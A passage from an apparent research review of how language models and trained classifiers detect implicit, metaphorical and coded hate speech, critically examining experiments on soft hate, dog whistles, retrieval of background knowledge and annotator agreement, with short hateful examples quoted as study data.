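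In the last column, GPT-5 mini's score on Latent Hatred falls within the 77 to 82 range that classifiers reach after training on that dataset. Su and colleagues don't describe the sample they used, so the comparison is approximate.

### Revealing the unstated steps

To find out why models miss soft hate, Su and colleagues had three small models judge each text alone, then with the argument's missing intermediate conclusion added, and finally with its missing rule as well. Detection rose at each step for all three. Qwen3 4B detected 23.0% of the vaguest items from the text alone, 92.4% with the intermediate conclusion, and 94.2% once the rule was added too.

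Su and colleagues conclude that models miss soft hate mainly because they don't make the inference, not because they can't recognise hate. It is well supported that the models can recognise hate, but less certain that they miss soft hate mainly because they don't make the inference. An intermediate conclusion such as "this group harms our community" is itself openly hostile, and it can name a group that the vaguest version leaves out. Qwen3 may therefore have flagged the added sentence regardless of what came before it. The researchers could have checked this by showing the added sentence by itself or attaching it to a harmless text.

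*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* adds background text to posts to help a classifier interpret them. With a background fact, the model still has to work out the hostile meaning, but the sentence added here is an intermediate conclusion that states much of that meaning.

### Whether soft hate should be flagged

Some of the benchmark's items are political arguments that a moderator arguably shouldn't remove. The basic headscarf item consists of two general statements about what public institutions do. A supporter of headscarf bans, a critic of them or a journalist could have written it. Su and colleagues call the items "policy-compliant", meaning they avoid explicit violations of platform rules. A model that lets such an item through may have detected the insinuation and correctly classified the item as allowed under the rules.

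Three annotators checked 500 items in each soft version. By majority vote, they found that a reader could infer a hostile view from 85% of the basic items, 76% of those with an indirect group name and 64% of the vaguest. They could identify the target in nearly all the basic items but only 68% of the vaguest.

A model that agreed perfectly with these annotators would therefore flag about 64% of the vaguest items. GPT-5 mini flagged 49.8%. If the checked items are typical, it caught between 22% and 78% of the valid ones, depending on how many of its flags were on items that the annotators rejected.

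The choice of targets adds to the problem, because the benchmark includes political groups and "the elite", which many definitions of hate speech don't protect. GPT-5 mini flagged 84.7% of the basic soft items about gay and lesbian people but only 20.0% of those about elites. Su and colleagues call elites a "clear failure mode", though they allow that "normative ambiguity" may contribute to gaps between groups. They prompt models to look for hate against "protected or identifiable groups", which could cover elites, but classifying criticism of the powerful as ordinary politics is also defensible.

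This objection doesn't excuse all the misses. GPT-5 mini also passed about 22% of the basic items about women, and DeepSeek-V3.1 passed 73%. An argument that a group should lose its rights can do harm even if every sentence is polite. Asking each model what conclusion the text supports would help show whether it missed the implication or considered it permissible.

### Metaphor

*Sheep’s Skin, Wolf’s Deeds* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared explicit, implicit and metaphorical hate, using 150 examples of each. One metaphorical example begins "Let the desert winds blow them gently home" and expresses the view that people from the Middle East should stay there. The models received a set of safety rules and had to say whether each text broke them.

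General-purpose models such as GPT-4o and specialised moderation models both detected explicit hate most often, implicit hate less often and metaphorical hate least often. Every general-purpose model caught more than 71% of the explicit examples, but the best on metaphor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, caught only 54.6% of the metaphorical ones. The test had no harmless metaphors, so it too measures only recall.

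The models also had less information than the three annotators who checked the examples. The annotators compared each metaphor with the explicit statement behind it, which the models were not given, and kept the metaphor only if they agreed that the hateful message was still discernible. Someone who reads only the line about desert winds might take it for a kind farewell.

In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues placed the hate in a conversation and recorded whether the model refused to continue or gave a warning. Each conversation opened with a neutral remark, for example about how neighbourhoods change. The researchers varied how many metaphorical messages came before an explicitly hateful one. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which each model objected.

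| What came before the explicit message | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 70B | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95 | 99 | 96 | 90 | 89 |
| Neutral opening only | 89 | 95 | 92 | 68 | 75 |
| Opening and one metaphor | 81 | 82 | 79 | 65 | 72 |
| Opening and two metaphors | 45 | 71 | 68 | 38 | 42 |
| Opening and three metaphors | 43 | 78 | 77 | 32 | 40 |

GPT-4o objected to 95% of the explicit messages when they appeared alone, but to fewer than half of the conversations in which two or three metaphors came first. Zeng and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the metaphors rather than the length of the conversation. But they didn't test conversations with the same number of harmless messages in place of the metaphors, so length could explain part of the decline. The neutral opening alone lowered Llama 3 70B's objection rate by 22 points.

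The conversations also measure how models reply to messages rather than how they classify them. The models were not asked whether a message was hateful, and a model could reply politely to a message it would label as hate if asked.

Some of the metaphors are doubtful examples of hate. In the published sample conversation, one message describes white children's friendships with non-white children as "a treasure to be cherished". It would be reasonable to classify that message as not hateful.

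It is also uncertain whether metaphor itself causes the difficulty. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) finds that scores on more general tests of figurative language depend more on features such as sentence length and shared vocabulary than on whether a text is metaphorical. Metaphorical hate may be rare in practice. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of seven hate speech datasets in which implicit hate made up 4.2% of the content, and implicit hate that used a rhetorical device such as metaphor made up only 0.9%.

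### Dog whistles

A dog whistle is a term that sounds innocent to most readers but carries a hostile meaning for an in-group. "Soy" usually refers to a bean, but in "That guy has soy face" it mocks a man as weak and effeminate. A model therefore has to identify the hidden meaning and infer whether the writer intended it.

*Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on 100 sentences. Half contained a dog whistle, and the rest either used a dog-whistle term in its innocent sense or had no such term. The prompt explained what a dog whistle is, and the model had to decide whether the sentence contained one and, if so, locate and define it. For comparison, 62 crowdworkers did the same tasks, choosing the term and its definition from lists of options. The table shows F1 scores.

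| | Detect | Locate | Define |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 64.8 | 33.6 | 29.7 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 83.1 | 56.3 | 46.7 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 85.7 | 48.0 | 37.1 |
| Mixtral, zero-shot | 61.9 | 45.3 | 43.2 |
| Gemini, zero-shot | 80.0 | 61.5 | 56.0 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 76.0 | 61.4 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4, few-shot | 87.4 | 68.2 | 61.9 |
| Mixtral, few-shot | 80.0 | 62.7 | 59.3 |
| Gemini, few-shot | 88.3 | 76.0 | 73.5 |

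The models did better than the crowdworkers on every task, except that zero-shot Mixtral scored slightly lower on detection. The crowdworkers' scores are a weak baseline, since answering "yes" to every sentence would give a detection F1 of 66.7. The workers weren't experts, and many probably didn't know the terms.

Zero-shot GPT-4 scored 85.7 on detecting dog whistles but 37.1 on explaining them. Kruk and colleagues found that models sometimes classified a sentence correctly because of some other provocative phrase in it.

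The gap between detecting and locating also appears with newer models. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) tested three of them on Chinese coded language. When the prompt included a taxonomy of coding methods, GPT-5.4 was 84% accurate at recognising whether a text contained coded language but located only 62% of the coded passages. Sonnet 4.6 located 66% and DeepSeek V4 59%.

Kruk and colleagues then made the task easier by giving the model a term and its coded meaning, and asking which of about ten sentences used the term in that sense. When they kept only answers that GPT-4 repeated over several runs, up to 96% of the sentences it selected were correct, but this also made it miss more coded uses. This suggests that not knowing or not retrieving the hidden meaning causes many of the errors in the first test. However, GPT-4 could also compare sentences with each other, and the researchers discarded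 its inconsistent answers, so the comparison between the tests isn't clean. The prompt's general explanation of dog whistles may help too. *IYKYK* (2025) describes an earlier study in which a language model was better at giving covert meanings when the prompt defined the concept.

The team used this method to collect 16,550 examples from Reddit and the US Congressional Record. When they checked 400 by hand, 85% were correct, or 89% if they counted terms with a coded meaning other than the one supplied. Most of the remaining errors were sentences that referred to the hostile meaning without endorsing it, such as a warning in Congress that the campaign against terrorism could become a war against Islam.

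### Terms that are not yet on a list

Supplying a definition works only if someone has already identified the term. In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) tested whether software can find new dog whistles by giving each system 20% of the known ones in a collection of posts and checking how many of the rest it could find.

Their own system, EarShot, starts with posts that contain the known terms and retrieves posts with similar meanings. In one version, a small open-weight language model then lists any dog whistles in the retrieved posts. In another, a classifier or language model first filters those posts, and a separate program then extracts keywords. The scores below are F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision, so that human reviewers have fewer false leads to check.

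| Posts | Best earlier method | EarShot, model lists terms | EarShot, keyword extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts that all contain a dog whistle | 5.9 | 23.3 | 14.6 |
| Gab, a network popular with the far right | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Twitter | 2.5 | 1.2 | 4.6 |

The low scores on Twitter come partly from suggestions that weren't on the researchers' list. Llama 3.1 8B found 60% of the hidden dog whistles there, but fewer than one in 100 of its suggestions were on the list. Some of the others could be genuine dog whistles that the list lacks, so the true precision may be somewhat higher. Sasse and colleagues also warn that the models may have seen the published list in training, which would inflate their scores. The researchers tested no large commercial models.

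The systems had particular trouble with emoji, ambiguous phrases and recent terms. They found older references such as "Rothschilds" but missed "jogger", a code word for black people that racists began using in 2020 after Ahmaud Arbery, a black man, was killed while out running. EarShot did find some newer terms on Reddit, including "genderist".

The newness of a coded term may not alone explain why the systems missed it. The language models that Sasse and colleagues used came out in 2023 and 2024, so their training text could easily have included discussions of "jogger" as a code word. But it would also have included far more sentences about people who jog. The systems also missed "Federal Reserve", a much older term with an equally ordinary meaning.

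## Experiments that supply the missing knowledge or reasoning steps

If models miss implicit hate because they lack facts, giving them the facts should raise their scores. Researchers have tested this by adding encyclopaedia text, slang definitions, the name of the target group or a written interpretation to each post. Most of these experiments change something else too, such as the number of labelled examples, the number of calls to a model or the wording of the prompt. Any of these changes can raise a score without supplying new knowledge.

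### Entity features and Wikipedia text

The earliest experiments used trained classifiers. In 2021, ElSherief and colleagues matched words and short phrases in each tweet to entries in Wikidata, a database of facts about people, places and things, or ConceptNet, a database of everyday associations between concepts. They averaged the embeddings of each tweet's matching entries, attached the average to BERT's encoding of the tweet, and trained a classification module on the result.

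| Classifier | Hate F1 | Macro F1 for the categories of hate |
|---|---|---|
| BERT with augmented training data | 70.4 | 58.6 |
| The same, with Wikidata | 69.9 | 54.4 |
| The same, with ConceptNet | 69.3 | 54.3 |

Neither database improved detection, and both lowered the category score by about 4 points. ElSherief and colleagues suggest that the task depends more on reasoning about how the entities in a tweet relate to each other. But the embeddings were also a crude way to supply facts, because "Islam" has the same embedding in a hateful tweet as in a harmless one. Only about half of the tweets matched anything in Wikidata.

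Jessica Lin's 2022 paper, *Leveraging World Knowledge in Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, used readable text instead. Lin used the Radboud Entity Linker to find names in each tweet, then added descriptions from the matching Wikipedia articles. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, by Joshua Brook and Ilia Markov, reports that Lin's macro F1 rose by 10 points for yes-or-no detection and fell by 11 points for the categories.

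Brook and Markov could not reproduce the gain. When they repeated the method, macro F1 fell from 72 to 70 for detection and from 51 to 47 for the categories. They blame the linker, which struggles with names that lack capital letters, as names in tweets often do. It found a name in only 45% of the tweets. In a sample of 100 tweets, it made 79 links, 18 of them wrong, and missed 28 names. They also used a larger version of the dataset than Lin did, which could explain part of the difference. With so many missing and mistaken links, we can't tell from this experiment whether correct facts would help.

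### Background written by a language model

Brook and Markov then had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write a paragraph of background for each of 21,480 tweets. They asked for any implicit meaning or sarcasm, information on obscure names, and relevant world knowledge, but did not mention hate speech in the prompt. For the tweet about Donald Trump and foreign workers, where the linker had returned a definition of trump cards, Gemini described the visa programme and the controversy over Trump's use of it.

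An encoder turned the tweets and paragraphs into embeddings, and the researchers trained a small neural network on 80% of them. The scores are averages over ten runs.

| Input | Macro F1 | Hate F1 | Macro F1 for the categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet alone | 72 | 65 | 51 |
| Tweet and linked Wikipedia text | 70 | 63 | 47 |
| Tweet and ConceptNet embeddings | 74 | 67 | 50 |
| Tweet and Gemini's background, encoded together | 73 | 66 | 53 |
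| Tweet and Gemini's background, encoded separately | 75 | 69 | 53 |
| Tweet that Gemini rewrote to include the background | 71 | 63 | 49 |
| No trained classifier, Gemini's own verdict | 70 | 65 | 26 |

Background information written by Gemini raised the classifier's macro F1 by at most 3 points, yet Gemini's own verdicts scored lower than a classifier that saw only the tweet. The classifier could learn from about 17,000 labelled tweets how the annotators treated such information, whereas Gemini had no labelled tweets.

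Unfamiliar definitions may also explain why Gemini did much worse on some categories than others. Its F1 for white grievance was 60, about the same as the best classifier's 61, but it scored only 8 for incitement and 11 for threats. The prompt listed the categories without defining them, and the dataset counts a tweet that praises Hitler as incitement, which the word's ordinary meaning wouldn't cover.

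The 3-point gain probably did not come entirely from knowledge. ConceptNet embeddings, which contain only general associations, raised the score to 74, just one point less than Gemini's tailored paragraphs did. Gemini's paragraphs also contained judgements. For "yes kill all christians", Gemini wrote that many definitions count calls for violence against religious groups as hate speech. A classifier can learn to rely on such remarks without using any background facts.

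In that case the remark didn't help. The classifier caught the tweet on its own but missed it with the background added, perhaps because the paragraph also discussed the history of Christianity. Brook and Markov counted 158 hateful tweets that the classifier missed only with background, and 187 harmless ones that it flagged only with background. One of the harmless tweets warns about what becoming a "groyper", a follower of a US white nationalist movement, does to a person's life. Gemini correctly explained the term, but the classifier then flagged the warning as hate. Together these errors affect 8% of the test set, so the background must have corrected more tweets than that to produce a net gain.

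The same method did better on a dataset of misogynous memes, where adding background raised the classifier's macro F1 from 79 to 85. Gemini scored 86 when it classified the memes itself. The classifier was given only the meme's text and a one-sentence description of the picture, while Gemini was given the picture itself, so the background Gemini wrote may have supplied visual details as well as outside knowledge.

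### Naming the target or the hidden meaning

Roy, Harshavardhan and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for hate speech detection*, added extra information to the models' prompts. They had GPT-3.5, the related text-davinci-003 and the small open model FLAN-T5 Large label 2,147 tweets from Latent Hatred as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hate. The prompts contained no labelled example tweets. The table shows macro F1.

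| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | text-davinci-003 | FLAN-T5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 32 | 36 | 63 |
| Definitions added | 36 | 42 | 66 |
| Model must also name the target | 35 | 47 | 63 |
| Model must also explain its label | 34 | 44 | 56 |
| Implied statement supplied | 33 | 39 | 54 |
| Target supplied, no explicit tweets | 61 | 68 | 57 |

Supplying the target raised GPT-3.5's score by about 9 points and didn't improve text-davinci-003's. Both models' unadjusted scores nearly doubled, but most of the increase came from a change in the test. The dataset doesn't list targets for explicit hate, so Roy and colleagues left those tweets out when they supplied the target. When they adjusted the plain prompt's scores to match, GPT-3.5's rose from 32 to 52 and text-davinci-003's from 36 to 68.

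Even the 9 points aren't good evidence that supplying the target helps a model interpret a tweet. The researchers gave the target of every harmless tweet as "none", so a model could have scored 100 by labelling only those tweets harmless.

The implied statement is closer to the missing inference, but supplying it raised the GPT models' scores by only 1 and 3 points and lowered FLAN-T5's by 9. Su and colleagues saw much larger gains when they revealed the unstated steps of soft hate, but their models only had to decide whether a text was hateful. When a model must choose among three labels, an openly hostile paraphrase might lead it to choose "explicit". Roy and colleagues also had no implied statements for harmless tweets, so they repeated the tweets in their place, which may suggest to a model that the tweets have a hidden meaning. With explanations in the prompt, text-davinci-003 often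 labelled harmless tweets as implicit hate.

Requiring a model to name the target or explain its label gives it no new facts but makes it write more. Naming the target raised text-davinci-003's score by 11 points and explaining the label raised it by 8, both more than supplying the implied statement did, but neither made much difference to GPT-3.5. The gains were also not additive. When the prompt included definitions and required an explanation, text-davinci-003 scored 32, lower than with the plain prompt.

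### Retrieved examples

Labelled examples can also help a prompted model, especially if they resemble the post in question. Kim and Lee tested this with Qwen2.5 7B in *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025). For each test tweet, they searched the Latent Hatred training set for tweets with similar wording and put eight of them in the prompt with their labels. Another version prioritized tweets about the same group.

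The full method starts with the examples about the same group. If those are a poor match and the model based its verdict on a phrase of one to three words, the method switches to the examples with the most similar wording.

| Examples in the prompt | Macro F1 | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 76.0 | 34 |
| Eight random tweets | 70.5 | 75.7 | 32 |
| Eight with similar wording | 73.8 | 74.7 | 26 |
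| Eight, same group first | 73.4 | 73.4 | 25 |
| Full method | 76.8 | 77.7 | 23 |

The random examples serve as a control. They raised macro F1 by only 1 point, far less than two examples did for some models in the LAHN study. The gain was probably small because Qwen already answered in the right form. Choosing examples with similar wording, rather than at random, added another 3 points.

Qwen's gain from the similar examples came from fewer false alarms, while its recall fell slightly. This suggests that the examples showed Qwen how the annotators had labelled similar tweets, rather than supplying facts it lacked. Searching for examples by shared words also worked better than searching by meaning, with a macro F1 of 73.8 against 72.3.

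The full method gained 3 more points but uses more computation, because it needs an initial verdict to determine whether to switch examples. Kim and Lee also used labelled data to choose the cut-off for a poor match. The score fell back to about 74 with only one of the two conditions for switching.

Relevant examples don't always reveal the hostile meaning. The method missed "I have even less sympathy for refugees now", which Qwen classified as a personal opinion, even though the prompt included a hateful tweet that mentioned refugees.

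### Step-by-step reasoning

Kim and Lee report that their method beat chain-of-thought prompting by 30 points, with a hate F1 of 72.7 against 42.4. This comparison is a weak test of reasoning because the wording of the prompt affected scores so much. Four other prompts without retrieved examples scored between 43.9 and 65.7. Kim and Lee's own prompt scored about 66 without examples, as calculated from its precision and recall, so most of the 30-point gain did not come from retrieval.

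In HARE, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, a large model writes step-by-step explanations for labelled posts, and a smaller model learns from both the explanations and the labels. Kim and Lee list F1 scores from 71.6 to 76.7 for three small models trained this way on Latent Hatred. The best one beat the retrieval method by 4 points, but it had learned from the whole training set. Kim and Lee don't list scores for the same models trained on labels alone, so we can't tell from their results how much the explanations helped.

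Wang and colleagues, who used the bubble tea post to illustrate multi-hop inference, also tried a version of HARE with GPT-4 and a few examples. Accuracy was 55.8% on Latent Hatred and 66.1% on SBIC, about 9 points lower on each than GPT-4 without HARE. This shows that adding explanations can make a prompted model less accurate, though it isn't a fair test of HARE as a training method.

### An adviser with access to Wikipedia

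In January 2026, Gajewska and colleagues combined background knowledge with a second opinion. One copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the moderator, receives a post and the name of the target group and gives a provisional verdict. If it is unsure, it can consult an adviser. The system then runs five Wikipedia searches about the group and uses the results to set up a second copy of Gemini as a representative of that community. The moderator makes the final decision after receiving the adviser's opinion.

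The researchers give the example of a post calling for "a return to how things were in the South before". Wikipedia's articles on slavery and segregation explain why this could be a threat to black Americans.

On the ToxiGen posts, Gemini caught 42% of the hate zero-shot and 59% with step-by-step reasoning. The system caught 75%, with almost the same success on harmless posts. Step-by-step reasoning alone, without Wikipedia or an adviser, therefore produced about half of the system's gain over zero-shot prompting.

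Gajewska and colleagues also ran the moderator without the adviser. It caught about 35% of the hateful posts on average. It caught none of those about LGBTQ people, although plain zero-shot prompting had caught 43% of them. The moderator could answer "unsure". If the researchers counted that as "not hateful", this would explain why it did so badly alone, and the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of advice.

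The experiment did not test an adviser without Wikipedia or a moderator that reads the Wikipedia text itself, so the remaining gain could come from the facts, the extra calls to the model, or the instruction to take the community's point of view. Some of the remaining errors would also be hard to fix with an encyclopaedia. For example, the system did not flag "Women already have the right to vote, so why are you fighting for it?", which contains a true statement but dismisses other struggles for equality.

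### Retrieval for implicit misogyny

In *RAGing Against Misogyny*, Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues (2026) used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant text and adds it to the prompt. They compared Wikipedia, slang entries from the online dictionary Wiktionary, and two academic books on misogyny as sources of knowledge.

The team tested Llama 3.1 8B on the Italian Facebook comments from Muti and colleagues' earlier study and on 2,344 English posts, mostly from SBIC. For the Italian comments, they could also add the headline of the news story each comment responded to. The table shows recall. The Italian figures are for prompts in Italian, and the versions with retrieved text include the headline.

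| Added text | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | 96.6 |
| Headline | 86.5 | – |
| Wikipedia | 88.1 | 96.2 |
| Slang definitions | 91.6 | 80.6 |
| Books on misogyny | 92.3 | 72.3 |

Retrieved text seems to help in Italian and hurt in English. Crescenzi and colleagues explain that the Italian comments refer more often to particular people and events, while many English posts are jokes that need little background. But as in the earlier study, they tested no harmless posts, so they could not measure false alarms.

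The Italian gains also can't come mainly from the retrieved text. The software found slang definitions for only 9.7% of the Italian comments, yet recall was 5.1 points higher than in the headline version. For the definitions to explain that rise, the headline version must have missed more than half of the comments in that small group, but it missed only 13.5% overall. The slang prompt's different instructions and examples are a likelier cause. Alternatively, the researchers may have calculated recall only for comments with a retrieved definition, in which case the two recall figures cover different sets of comments.

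Adding the headline tests the effect of missing knowledge more cleanly, because it gives the model information that the comment's original readers had. It raised recall on the Italian comments from 77.1 to 89.1 with English prompts, but by only 2.7 points with Italian prompts.

Crescenzi and colleagues found stronger evidence that retrieval improves explanations. Two of the researchers compared explanations for 100 posts in each language without knowing which version had produced them. The table shows how often they preferred each kind when it was available.

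| Source of the explanation | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 21.5% | 46.0% |
| Wikipedia | 23.7% | 36.1% |
| Slang definitions | 25.5% | 50.0% |
| Books on misogyny | 40.8% | 53.8% |

The percentages can add up to more than 100 because the researchers could choose more than one explanation. The books helped most, though they mostly contain ideas about misogyny rather than facts about the people or events in a post.

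Retrieved slang definitions sometimes corrected a misunderstanding. In one English post, the writer asks why "roasties", an insult for women, wear "the mask", meaning make-up. Without retrieval, Llama interpreted "roasties" as something women wear. But for another post with the same word, the definition led Llama to give an explanation about promiscuity, when the joke was about the idea that a woman could never be lonely.

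### Different treatment for different posts

Missing facts can only explain failures on posts that require facts. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published a system that first sorts posts into the three types that their content moderators had used, then treats each type differently:

- **Shallow (obvious meaning):** a BERT model trained on a handful of labelled posts gives the verdict.
- **Targeted (reference to a person, place or event):** GPT-4 writes an explanation of the references in the post, and a BERT model classifies the post and explanation together.
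- **Context-dependent (missing context):** GPT-4 gives the verdict itself, following a set of written rules that other copies of GPT-4 have revised by studying errors on ten labelled posts.

Wang and colleagues also tried each treatment on the other types of post. The table shows accuracy on the two English datasets.

| Posts | BERT alone | BERT with GPT-4's explanation | GPT-4 with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
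| Latent Hatred, shallow | 63.7 | 52.6 | 71.0 |
| Latent Hatred, targeted | 60.4 | 81.2 | 72.5 |
| Latent Hatred, context-dependent | 60.4 | 63.9 | 68.1 |
| SBIC, shallow | 81.6 | 75.2 | 88.8 |
| SBIC, targeted | 66.6 | 84.5 | 81.6 |
| SBIC, context-dependent | 66.2 | 71.3 | 80.9 |

On Latent Hatred, the explanation treatment raised BERT's accuracy by 21 points for targeted posts and 3 for context-dependent posts, but lowered it by 11 for shallow ones. The pattern was the same on SBIC. This is some of the best evidence that missing knowledge matters, because the gain is largest where a post refers to something outside the text. Background may also add so little on average because losses on some posts cancel out gains on others.

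However, the two BERT treatments differ in more than the explanations. The second also trains on the unlabelled test posts, using its own predictions as labels. This extra training could explain the whole pattern only if it helped targeted posts far more than the others, which is possible but not obvious.

GPT-4 with rules beat BERT alone on all three types, even shallow posts, which supposedly need no special reasoning, so much of its advantage may come from the stronger model. Wang and colleagues still use BERT for shallow posts because it takes a few hundredths of a second, while GPT-4 takes seconds or longer.

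Better sorting would add little, since using categories assigned by people raised overall accuracy by only 0.6 points on each English dataset. Much worse sorting lowered accuracy on SBIC from 82.3% to 51.9%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to posts getting the wrong treatment. But each treatment was at least 66% accurate on every type of SBIC post, so poor sorting alone should not have lowered overall accuracy that far, and another fault probably contributed.

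### Gains from the system and from the base model

Wang and colleagues compared the full system with GPT-4 and Llama 3 given ordinary prompts. They also ran the system with other language models in place of GPT-4. The table shows accuracy.

| Model | Latent Hatred | SBIC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ordinary prompt | 64.5 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3, ordinary prompt | 55.9 | 67.4 |
| System with GPT-4 | 69.6 | 82.3 |
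| System with DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2 | 76.7 |
| System with Qwen2.5 7B | 64.7 | 72.4 |
| System with Gemini 2.5 | 61.5 | 72.9 |
| System with Llama 3 8B | 61.9 | 69.1 |

With GPT-4, the system gained 5 points on Latent Hatred and 7 on SBIC. It is unclear how much of this gain came from labelled examples. Wang and colleagues say in their methods that the ordinary prompts included five examples, but they call these models' abilities "zero-shot" when discussing the results. If the ordinary prompts had no examples, the system's use of labelled posts could explain part of the gain.

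Replacing Llama 3 8B with GPT-4 inside the system made a bigger difference, 8 points on Latent Hatred and 13 on SBIC. Of the other models tested in the system, only Qwen beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt on Latent Hatred, by 0.2 points. Gemini 2.5's low score may mean that the prompts suited GPT-4 better, since GPT-4 was the default model for the English tests.

Extra computation can also raise a score without adding outside facts. DuPL, a method that Wang and colleagues rebuilt for comparison, has GPT-4 pick out possibly hateful elements of a post and generate arguments about each one. It made 2.47 model calls per post, compared with about 0.7 for Wang and colleagues' system.

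On Latent Hatred, DuPL raised GPT-4's hate F1 from 66.1 to 74.0, higher than the system's 71.5, but raised its accuracy only from 64.5% to 66.9%. If half of the test tweets were hateful, these figures imply that GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt caught about 69% of the hateful tweets and flagged about 40% of the harmless ones, while with DuPL it caught about 94% and flagged about 60%. The extra argument therefore seems to have made GPT-4 much more likely to label a tweet hateful, but only slightly better at telling hateful tweets from harmless ones.

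## Human judgements and the reliability of the labels

In all of these scores, a model's answer counts as an error whenever it differs from the dataset's label. But the people who labelled the posts often disagreed with each other, so some of these errors may be cases where the label itself is disputable.

### How often Latent Hatred's annotators agreed

Three crowdworkers labelled each tweet in Latent Hatred. ElSherief and colleagues report that at least two of them agreed on 95.3% of the tweets, but all three agreed on only 45.6%. About half of the tweets therefore got their label by a two-to-one vote. Some of those splits were between explicit and implicit hate, which makes no difference when a model only has to decide whether a tweet is hateful.

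These figures also show that, on average, a worker matched the final label for about 83% of the tweets that got one, even though the worker's own vote helped to decide it. The trained classifiers' accuracy was mostly between 77% and 84%. The comparison is loose because the workers chose from three labels and the classifiers from two, but it fits the suspicion that inconsistent labels limit how high any classifier can score.

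ElSherief and colleagues also give an intraclass correlation of 0.616, which they call moderate. This is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between tweets, as opposed to differences between workers or chance. It would be 1 if workers always rated a tweet identically. The version they used describes the average of several ratings, which is more reliable than a single one. They put the number of raters at 118, the whole pool of workers, but only three of them rated each tweet. If 0.616 is the reliability R of a three-person average, the reliability of one worker is

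R / (3 − 2R) = 0.616 / 1.768 = 0.35

About two-thirds of the variation in single ratings would then come from the worker or from chance.

The three research assistants who sorted the implicit tweets into categories could also choose "other" or "not hate". ElSherief and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which measures how much annotators agree beyond chance, was 0.61 on 150 tweets after training and 0.55 in another check halfway through. Two annotators picking labels at random, in the same proportions as the experts, would agree on about 22% of tweets. These kappas therefore mean that two experts agreed on roughly 70% of the tweets in the first check and 65% in the second.

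| Label | Kappa, first check | Kappa, second check |
|---|---|---|
| Threats and intimidation | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Incitement to violence | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| White grievance | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Not hate | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Inferiority language | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Irony | 0.40 | 0.31 |

The figures for threats and irony are probably based on only a few tweets each. The "not hate" row matters most for detection, because it shows that trained experts often disagreed about whether a tweet was hateful. Outside these checks, each expert worked on a separate part of the data, so most of the category labels are one person's judgement.

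The experts rejected 756 (15%) of the 4,909 tweets that the crowd had labeled as implicit hate. A study that uses the crowd's labels still counts those 756 as hateful, so a model that agreed with the experts on all 4,909 would have a recall of 85%. Because the experts didn't review the tweets that the crowd had labeled harmless, there is no similar estimate of how much hate the crowd missed.

### Later reviews of the labels

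In an appendix to *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov report a substantial number of doubtful labels in Latent Hatred. One tweet, labelled as hateful in the stereotype category, reads "Berlin is the new Jerusalem: more and more Israeli Jews moving to Germany", followed by the hashtag #swrm and a link. They think it merely reports a trend. Gemini guessed that the hashtag referred to a German broadcaster, but if a hate group used it, a reader who recognised it would have good reason to take the tweet as a complaint about Jews.

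In *An In-depth Analysis of Implicit and Subtle Hate Speech Messages*, Ocampo, Sviridova and colleagues (2023) relabelled part of Latent Hatred for ISHate, a collection drawn from seven datasets. They used a definition based on Meta's policy, which excludes criticism of immigration policy, and discarded the few posts across their sources that didn't meet it. They kept 617 tweets labelled implicit in Latent Hatred and reclassified 317 of them as explicit, because they counted any post with literally hateful wording as explicit.

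This review mostly supports the judgement that the tweets are hateful. It casts more doubt on tests that require a model to tell explicit from implicit hate. In Im's study, Qwen2 scored badly largely because it labelled implicit tweets as explicit, and Ocampo and colleagues' annotators also labelled 51% of their implicit tweets as explicit.

### ChatGPT's disagreements with the dataset

The best-known test of whether people side with a model or with the labels dates from January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. For *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2023) gave ChatGPT 795 tweets from the implicit class of Latent Hatred. Each prompt contained a tweet, the instruction "Answer yes or no for whether the post is implicitly hateful," and a request for a one-sentence explanation.

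The researchers started a new chat for each tweet, collected three answers to the prompt, and scored "yes" as 1, "no" as −1 and anything else as 0. A tweet with a positive average counted as hateful and one with a negative average as not hateful. This method classified 636 tweets as hateful (80%), 146 as not hateful and 13 as uncertain.

One tweet got all three kinds of answer. The writer asks whether identitarianism is "more of a viable future option" than the alt-right label, and adds that Identity Evropa seems to be going that way. Identity Evropa was a US white nationalist group. ChatGPT's answers were:

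- **Unclear:** the group is known for promoting white supremacist views, but the tweet only asks for an opinion and contains nothing hateful.
- **Yes:** the tweet discusses a white supremacist group and promotes the idea of a white-centred future.
- **No:** the tweet compares two ideologies and doesn't promote hate towards anyone.

ChatGPT identified the group's politics in both the "yes" and the "unclear" answers, so missing knowledge can't explain this disagreement. The answers differ over whether a friendly question about a racist movement is itself hateful. The dataset gives the tweet's implied statement as "non-white people are enemies", but the writer says nothing close to that.

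Huang and colleagues then had crowdworkers judge the 159 tweets on which ChatGPT did not agree with the dataset. Three workers rated each tweet under each of three conditions, on the same scale from −1 to 1. The last column converts the mean rating into a share of votes, assuming nobody answered "not sure".

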